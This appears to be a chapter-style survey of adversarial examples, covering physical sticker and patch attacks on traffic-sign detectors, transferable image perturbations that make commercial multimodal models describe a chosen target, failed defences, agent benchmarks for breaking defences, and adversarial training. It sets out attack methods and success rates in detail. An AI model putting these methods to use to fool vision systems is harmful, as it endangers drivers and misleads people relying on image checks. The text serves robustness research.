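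The table shows how often the network gave the correct label when each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each row uses about 100 randomly chosen images.

| Attack | Altered image, as a file | Altered image, photographed | Unaltered image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

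The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on digital files but the least effective on printed images. Printing and photographing restored the correct label for 72.2% of the images that had fooled the classifier under this attack, compared with 12.5% under the single-step attack. When pixel values could change by at most 2 instead of 16, these figures rose to 82.1% and 61.1%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

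They also tried using only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. This helped the single-step attack but weakened the other two, and photographing now undid 87.5% of the errors from the least-likely-class attack. High confidence on a file therefore did not reliably predict that the image would still fool the network once photographed. In separate tests on files, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had much more, in some cases undoing 80% to 90% of the errors from the multi-step attacks.

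### Patterns made for the camera

An attacker can prepare for the camera by simulating it during the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered image $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log \Pr(\text{target class}\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is a random change of angle, distance, lighting or noise, $d$ measures the visible difference from the original $x$, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. A similar search produced the toaster sticker.

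For a solid object, $x$ is the colouring of its surface, and $t$ produces a picture of the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of that picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the surface colours. Athalye and colleagues also simulated printing errors by multiplying each colour by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They kept all colour values within the valid range during the search.

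"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a turtle and a baseball made on a colour 3D printer, with perturbations meant to get them classified as the randomly chosen targets "rifle" and "espresso". Inception v3 was tested on 100 photographs of each object, taken from many viewpoints. It classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as a turtle in 2%, and as something else in 16%, often a class related to rifles, such as "revolver" or "holster". It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. It always recognised the same objects when they were printed without a perturbation.

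Two objects are a small sample. In a simulation with 200 combinations of object and target, success rates averaged 83.4% but varied widely. Fooling a classifier across a wider range of conditions, such as more viewpoints, generally requires a larger perturbation.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked real stop signs with black and white stickers. Their search used photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles, along with simulated changes, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first let the search change any part of the sign but penalised it for changing many pixels. They then placed the stickers where the changes had concentrated. This attack comes closer than most to exploiting a few over-weighted pixels, but it shows only that the classifier was sensitive in those places, which might contain the real evidence that identifies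 the sign.

The team had trained the classifier, a small network, on 17 kinds of American road sign. One set of stickers made it classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. A second set, shaped like graffiti, did so from 10 of the 15. The team then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. With the first set of stickers, it labeled 84.8% of these frames "speed limit 45".

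In all of these tests, the team cropped the pictures to the sign by hand. When they used looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time. A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, so later studies have mostly attacked object detectors, which do both.

### Patches on thousands of real signs

Researchers can learn little about signs in general by driving past one, and pasting patches onto pictures at random ignores how they would look on the road. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues combined the advantages of both approaches. They collected 14,651 traffic signs from street photographs around the world and worked out the angle and lighting of each, so that a program can draw any patch onto a sign with matching perspective, brightness and contrast. To choose the best rendering method, they compared drawn patches with 44 photographs of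 real printed ones.

The attacker had full access to the detectors but had to use one patch for all signs of a class, computed from five photographs. The table shows the percentage of signs that three ordinarily trained detectors missed or assigned to the wrong class:

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
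| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 |

The smallest patch added 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. They note that the largest patch, which worked on many signs, was about the size used in earlier studies of stop signs.

Simpler tests had made the attack look more dangerous than it is. In a version of the benchmark with 11 broad classes of sign, the smallest patch hid 28% to 39% of the signs that the detectors found without it. On computer-drawn signs, it hid 57% to 89%. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, probably because a patch in shade loses contrast.

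The paper's text understates the results for the 11-class version. It says the smallest patch increased the share of missed signs by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the accompanying figures show increases of 23 to 31. The attacker had 50 photographs per class in this version instead of five, and the extra photographs may explain part of the higher success rate.

### Cars sold in 2023 and 2024

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed patches on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. The cars' detectors were secret, so they designed each attack against two openly available ones, and success depended on transfer to the cars' systems. They drove at 5 mph towards stop signs and 25 mph signs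 on an empty rooftop car park and recorded whether the car displayed the sign when it should.

Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two both hid a stop sign from the same car, and succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer.

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason, which is that some cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the patch has a 90% chance of working at each, independent of the others, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. A fake sign needs to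 be detected only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance of success. Real moments are not independent, since successive pictures look alike, but the difference between hiding and faking remains.

However, memory can't explain which car was vulnerable. The patches fooled one of the three cars that keep signs in memory, and no attack worked on the one car that doesn't. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the open ones.

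The tests covered only attacks that hide signs, at low speed, and the attackers knew nothing about the cars' detectors. An attack designed for a particular car model might do better. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate includes all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

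### Models that describe images

Multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about pictures in sentences instead of choosing from a list of classes. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model then uses to produce the answer. The encoders of commercial models are secret, but many other encoders are openly available. One of the best known is CLIP, which is trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers.

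Instead of a target class, the attacker chooses a target image, say a photograph of a dog. The search then changes the source image $x$ until several open encoders $f_m$ represent it much as they represent the target:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_m w_m \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and $w_m$ is the weight given to each encoder. If a secret encoder responds to similar patterns, it passes numbers resembling those for a dog to its language model, which then describes a dog.

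Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five open encoders and 300 small steps, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They also matched local details of the two pictures and applied several changes of brightness and colour balance in every step so that the perturbation would not depend on exact values. In a test on six commercial models, leaving out these brightness and colour changes lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

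To measure success, Jia and colleagues had the model under attack describe both the altered image and the target image. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026 they ran the attack on several recent models, with 1,000 image pairs for each.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used the same limit of 16/255 but required a similarity of only 0.3, and tested 100 pairs. The method covers parts of the source image, has a model describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation where covering the image changes the description most. One version gets these descriptions from an open model, and the other sends 121 queries per image to the model under attack.

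| Model | Jia and colleagues, no queries | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, no queries | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 81% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | – | – |

Chance explains almost none of this success. An older attack in the comparison by Jia and colleagues succeeded in only 0.1% of cases on average, so the descriptions of two randomly paired pictures hardly ever match. The perturbations also remained fairly effective after ordinary image processing. In the test on six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%.

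Adversarial images also fooled models that reason at length before answering. Without querying the target model, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy succeeded in 81% of cases on OpenAI's o3 and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. They report weaker results when the perturbations had to be smaller.

### What counts as a misreading

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rule. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assigned three keywords to each target image. With queries, GPT-5's descriptions matched at least one keyword in 91% of cases, but all three in only 22%. A success therefore often means the model reported something related to the target without describing it accurately. People who checked 300 of the automatic verdicts agreed with 93.7% of them, so the scoring seems to apply this loose standard reliably.

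Success rates are much lower under a much stricter rule. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for a required similarity of 0.9. At that threshold, its own attack, the strongest in that comparison, succeeded in 3.8% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threshold probably also excludes many real misreadings, because two descriptions of the same photograph can easily differ in wording and detail.

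Other studies use different measures. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% on the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. It counts an attack as successful if CLIP's score for how well the caption fits the picture falls below a set level, so the caption need not describe any particular target. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether a picture and a text match, after an attack that altered both. It reports that small GPT-5 models resisted the attack better than small GPT-4.1 models.

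The same attack can have very different success rates in two studies. For an earlier method called M-Attack, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 30.9% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 42.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 81% on Gemini and 9% on Claude. Their lower threshold for success could explain the higher figure for Gemini, but not the lower one for Claude. The choice of encoders or image pairs may matter as much as the model under attack, so small differences between commercial models are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

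The scores also don't show whether the model still detected the original object. A classifier chooses one label, but a description could mention both a boat and a dog, and similarity to the target measures only whether the dog appears.

### How much this matters in practice

These attacks may matter less in practice because attackers have easier means. Anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. Kurakin and colleagues mention that some face recognition systems accept a photograph of an authorised person held up to the camera, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. Hingun and colleagues add that a patch 10 inches wide is likely to attract attention, and so loses much of what makes adversarial perturbations troubling.

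But a missing sign attracts attention too, and people will replace it. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti because most people ignore graffiti. Human drivers would still stop at a sign with these stickers, so it might go unreported, while a car that relied on its camera could drive on. With the driver-assistance systems Wang and colleagues tested, a person is still driving and can see the sign.

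Online models are more exposed than cars, because the attacker controls the exact file and can try again as often as the service allows. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show one altered picture that several commercial models described in terms of the same target. If a company acts on such a model's answers to thousands of pictures without checking them, a misreading can have consequences before anyone notices.

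Simpler methods often exist here too. Someone who wants a model to label an image "dog" can upload a photograph of a dog. A perturbation is useful only when the model must label an image as something other than what people see in it, as when a seller wants a picture to pass an automatic check and still show buyers the real product.

All of these measurements come from researchers' own experiments, so they show what an attacker could achieve, but not whether anyone has caused an accident or committed fraud with such an image. For road signs, the tests on production cars are the best indication of the present risk from published attacks, which appears low for most of the cars tested. For models that describe uploaded pictures, the risk depends mainly on which decisions people base on the descriptions, since misreadings are easy to produce with open encoders.

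## Defences that failed, and how a defence is tested

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later tests showed to be ineffective. Many made perturbations harder to find without removing them. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could change the search and find perturbations again.

### Defensive distillation

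Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to shrink the gradients that attackers follow. Their method divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the confidences more even. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 give confidences of 95%, 5% and 0.2% at $T=1$, but 38%, 33% and 28% at $T=20$. The training has four steps:

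1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and store its confidences as new labels. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% 7, 40% 1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the new labels to make the second network's output change more gradually around each image. They tested the defence with the saliency map attack, which could change up to 112 input values. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. *On the Effectiveness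 of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

The fourth step undoes the smoothing by returning the temperature to 1. A network that has to give confident answers while the softmax divides its logits by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these logits, so almost every confidence is extremely close to 0 or 1.

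In this invented example with two classes, δ is the size of a perturbation, and the distilled network's logits are exactly 100 times those of the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the right class | 5 − 20δ | 500 − 2,000δ |
| Confidence in the wrong class at δ = 0 | 0.7% | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ % |
| Rate at which that confidence rises with δ | 0.13 | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹⁴ |
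| δ at which the label changes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gradient of the distilled network's confidence has practically vanished, but the same perturbation still changes the label. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so a program would round this gradient to zero. Even an attack that needs only the gradient's sign then has no direction to follow.

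The saliency map attack normally uses logits, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax outputs against distilled networks. According to Carlini and Wagner, the logit version would fail too, because it weights a change in a very negative logit as heavily as a change in the largest one, although only the second is likely to affect the label. Larger logits make this problem worse.

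They fixed this by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient of the confidences. They also simplified how the attack picks pixels. On MNIST, the modified attack reached its target class against a distilled network 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change slightly more pixels. Distillation evidently offered no protection, but these results don't show that it makes a network weaker, because the attack had been tuned for distilled networks.

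The margin-loss attack avoids the problem because its loss is computed from the logits. In the example, the margin changes at a rate of 2,000, however small the confidence is. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks of this kind always succeeded, with or without distillation. They also broke the defence by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler targeted attacks also get past distillation.

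### Three ways to obscure a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that are useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits that the original papers had set.

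Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, which Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value $x$ to the nearest quarter before classifying it, and the margin of the right class is 0.9 − 4 × (rounded value − 0.5). At $x=0.50$ the margin is 0.9. Raising $x$ to 0.51 does not change the margin, so the gradient is zero. But at 0.63 the rounded value becomes 0.75, the margin falls to −0.1 and the label changes.

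To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues ran it unchanged to compute the scores, but replaced the step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation during backpropagation. In the example, treating the rounded value as $x$ gives a gradient of −4, so the attacker correctly raises $x$.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers accepted the argument that networks are too linear and meant the encoding to break that linearity. In practice, it mainly hindered attacks by depriving them of useful gradients. When an attack replaced each jump in the encoding with a smooth ramp during backpropagation, accuracy fell to zero.

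Other defences change the image at random, so the gradient differs on every run. One of them enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 331 × 331, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. Its designers had said that attacking all the variations was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws of these changes, as in the search that produced the turtle, and reached the target class every time. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

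The remaining type comes from long chains of computation, where one network's output becomes the next one's input. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change along the chain. With a factor of 0.5 at each of 100 stages, the gradient shrinks to about $10^{-30}$ of its size, and with a factor of 2 it grows to about $10^{30}$ times its size. An attacker can replace the chain with an approximation or search over a different set of variables.

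The table compares the accuracy the designers reported under their own attacks with the re-test results. For CIFAR-10 and the random resizing, the attacks could change each pixel value by about 8/255.

| Defence | Test images | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with training on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
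| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compression, image quilting and similar steps | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly switches off internal features and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. The attack on a method for detecting adversarial images reduced accuracy to 5%, although its designers had not proposed it as a defence. The two methods whose gradients remained useful to an attacker both trained the network on attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

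### Cleaning the image first

Several of these defences process the picture before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found that JPEG compression undid many errors, but they had computed their perturbations without accounting for compression. An attacker who accounts for compression can look for perturbations that survive it.

Guo and colleagues (2018) tested five kinds of clean-up on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, storing colours less precisely, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small pieces of unaltered photographs. The cleaned picture has to resemble the original for the classifier to recognise it, so during backpropagation an attacker can treat the clean-up as if it changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues did this, used averaging to handle the random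 steps, and got the classifier to output every target class.

More elaborate methods use a generative model, which has learned what typical images look like. PixelDefend searches among images close to the received one for the picture to which its model assigns the highest probability. Athalye and colleagues also tried it on a network trained on attacked images, where it added no further protection.

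Defense-GAN, the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, replaces a digit with the closest picture that its generator can produce. They found pictures among the generator's own outputs that looked like the original digit but received a different label. A perfect search for the closest picture would leave these unchanged. The actual search is inexact and alters even these pictures, so their best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The defence's remaining accuracy came from this inexact search, not from the principle behind it.

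Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. These methods add random noise to the received image to mask part of the perturbation, then use the model to remove the noise. This combines randomness with a long chain of computation, so a test that doesn't deal with both can greatly overstate the protection. *DiffHammer* (2024) re-examines this approach, called diffusion-based purification. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, cites *DiffHammer*.

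### Warning signs and standard tests

A designer can often notice an obscured gradient without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should raise suspicion:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
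- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. It could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed.
- Random changes within the budget produce errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the success rate.

Thermometer encoding combined with training on attacked images showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Their white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, but perturbations transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list of signs may not be complete, so a defence that shows none of them can still be weak.

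They also recommend an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If a test uses several attacks, an image should count as correctly classified only if all of them fail on it. For example, if two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

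A defence can still fail after a test that its designers call adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences whose designers had all tried to test them adaptively. The team found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one must be carefully adjusted to the defence.

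A fixed set of attacks can still set a minimum standard. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the most common one. It combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning:

- Two are forms of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One follows the ordinary training loss. The other divides a margin between logits by the gap between the highest and third-highest logit, so multiplying all logits by 100, as distillation does, makes no difference.
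- One looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to another class.
- One is the Square Attack, which uses only scores and can therefore succeed where the gradients are useless.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in the same year, uses AutoAttack to compare models under the same perturbation budgets. It generally excludes defences with zero gradients, random steps or an optimisation loop inside the classifier. These are largely the features that make standard attacks fail, so a high place on the leaderboard is better evidence of robustness than high accuracy under AutoAttack for an arbitrary defence.

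### A defence from 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid the old mistakes. It copies the picture at several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, and feeds all the copies into one network. It then takes a set of logits from each of several layers, not just the last, and combines them using a rule called CrossMax.

For each layer, CrossMax subtracts the highest logit from all of them. For each class, it then subtracts the highest result from any layer. The final score of a class is its third-highest value. Here is an invented case with four layers, in which an attacker has produced an extreme value in the last:

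| Layer | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | "Cat" after subtraction | "Dog" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 |

Plain averaging of the logits gives 3 for "cat" and 10.75 for "dog", so one layer overrides the other three. CrossMax gives 0 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", and the label stays correct. But near this point, only the third layer affects the difference between these scores, so the gradient gives an attacker no information about the other three.

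The paper claimed 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. As further evidence that the defence worked, it reported that an attack starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat" produced visible cat-like features, which is typical of networks that do resist attacks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code. They first checked the original attack on a modified version of the network built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of them, so it was too weak to support the claims. Their own attack computed perturbations on a version with plain averaging instead of CrossMax and then applied them to the real defence. The table shows accuracy when each pixel value could change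 by up to 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With CrossMax replaced during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images, so the figures could be off by several points, but the fall is far larger than that. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have made the defence look strong. The cat-like features were also weak evidence of robustness, because although robust networks often produce them, this network produced them without being robust.

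The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error. The attack ran in stages, and the program measured each stage's budget from the result of the previous stage, so the total change could grow with every stage. Some perturbations were ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and use a separate program to check them against the original defence, a sensible precaution for any such test.

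They needed no new technique to break the defence. They think the problem now is mostly how thoroughly designers test their own work. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that progress on small perturbations has been slow and that careless tests have often hindered it.

### Breaking defences with AI agents

An AI agent may be able to break a defence if doing so mostly takes patience with known methods. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents do this. Carlini and colleagues started from about 612,000 research papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with published code. Most of the code did not run even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a course for students, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

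The agent receives the code of a defence, a budget and 1,000 images to alter. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on the unaltered images. The first results came out in March 2025, and Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, the conference version of that July, added newer ones:

| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
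|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March version also gives the 13% as 6 of 51 defences in one place and 9 of 51 in another, neither of which comes to 13%.

Much of the difficulty had little to do with adversarial examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. None of the agents in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

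Even a perfect attacker may not be able to score 100%, because some defences work. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images kept slightly more than half of its accuracy under their twenty-step attack, so it would count as unbroken by this rule. A break on the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence fails, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences in a simplified form or with poor settings.

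These results qualify Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No fixed program could adapt to thirteen different defences, but by mid-2025 agents that read the code and revise their attack had broken more than a third of the research defences. AI models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what current agents can do.

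## Training on attacked images, and proofs for small perturbations

The two defences that survived the 2018 re-tests both trained the network on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training. It aims to make the network less sensitive instead of hiding its gradients. Other designers structure the network to limit its sensitivity, so they can prove that no small perturbation changes a given label.

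### Adversarial training

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tried training on a mixture of original and altered images, but their search for perturbations was too slow for large experiments. The fast gradient sign method needs only one extra gradient per image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used it to compute new perturbations throughout training, based on the network's current weights, and minimised the average of the losses on the original and altered images.

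On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, training on attacked images reduced a maxout network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes. Training on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel hardly helped, leaving the error rate on attacked digits at 86.2%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, so the network seldom trains on a harmful one.

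The 17.9% applies only to the single-step attack used in training, and a search with more steps might do better. Mądry and colleagues therefore defined the goal in terms of the worst perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and δ can be any perturbation within the budget. The maximum describes the attacker's task and the minimum describes the trainer's. The training loop alternates between them:

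1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, start from a random point within the budget and run several steps of projected gradient descent against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and use backpropagation to find how the loss changes with each weight.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, then return to step 1 with the next batch.

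Step 4 holds the worst perturbation fixed, although it shifts as the weights change. This is reasonable if step 2 has found a maximum, because a slight shift there hardly affects the loss.

The method doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search in step 2 finds a strong perturbation but not provably the worst one. If the loss were small even for the worst perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed. The method also needs larger networks than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the boundary between classes, which has to be more complicated to stay away from every training image.

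The results in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" have held up well. The paper's CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under the paper's own twenty-step attack. In late 2020, RobustBench listed the network at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

### The effect on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues could work out what adversarial training does. Let the two classes be $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and let the score be $w\cdot x+b$. The margin of the correct class is then $y(w\cdot x+b)$, and the ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. An attacker who can change each value by ε lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

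$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;-\;y(w\cdot x+b)}\Big)$$

The printed formula also multiplies the first term by $y$, which is correct for only one of the two classes.

The new term penalises the sum of the absolute weights. One form of weight decay penalises the same sum, but adds it to the loss from outside, as $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$. The difference matters once the classifier gets an image right by a wide margin. In this invented example, the attacker can lower the margin by 2:

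| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Loss under attack | Rate at which the loss rises with the penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Adversarial training puts almost no pressure on the weights to shrink once the attacker can no longer come close to changing the predicted label, whereas weight decay would apply the same pressure in all three rows.

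Weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do when there are many classes or layers, because one perturbation usually can't exploit all the weights at once. In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong, and the network misclassified more than 5% of its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

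### Penalties on the input gradient

In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the linear weights. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, then

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A designer can therefore add the last term to the training loss instead of generating attacked images. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, which let each pixel change by only 0.5% of its range, this worked about as well as adversarial training.

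When larger perturbations are allowed, the gradient at the original image can underestimate how much an attacker can change the output. In the earlier example with three pixel values, this gradient predicts that an attacker can raise the wrong class's margin to −0.045 at most, but two steps of projected gradient descent raised it to 0.015. A network can also keep the penalty low without becoming safer. If it is extremely confident in the right label, the gradient of its loss is tiny, as in defensive distillation, even if the decision boundary is close.

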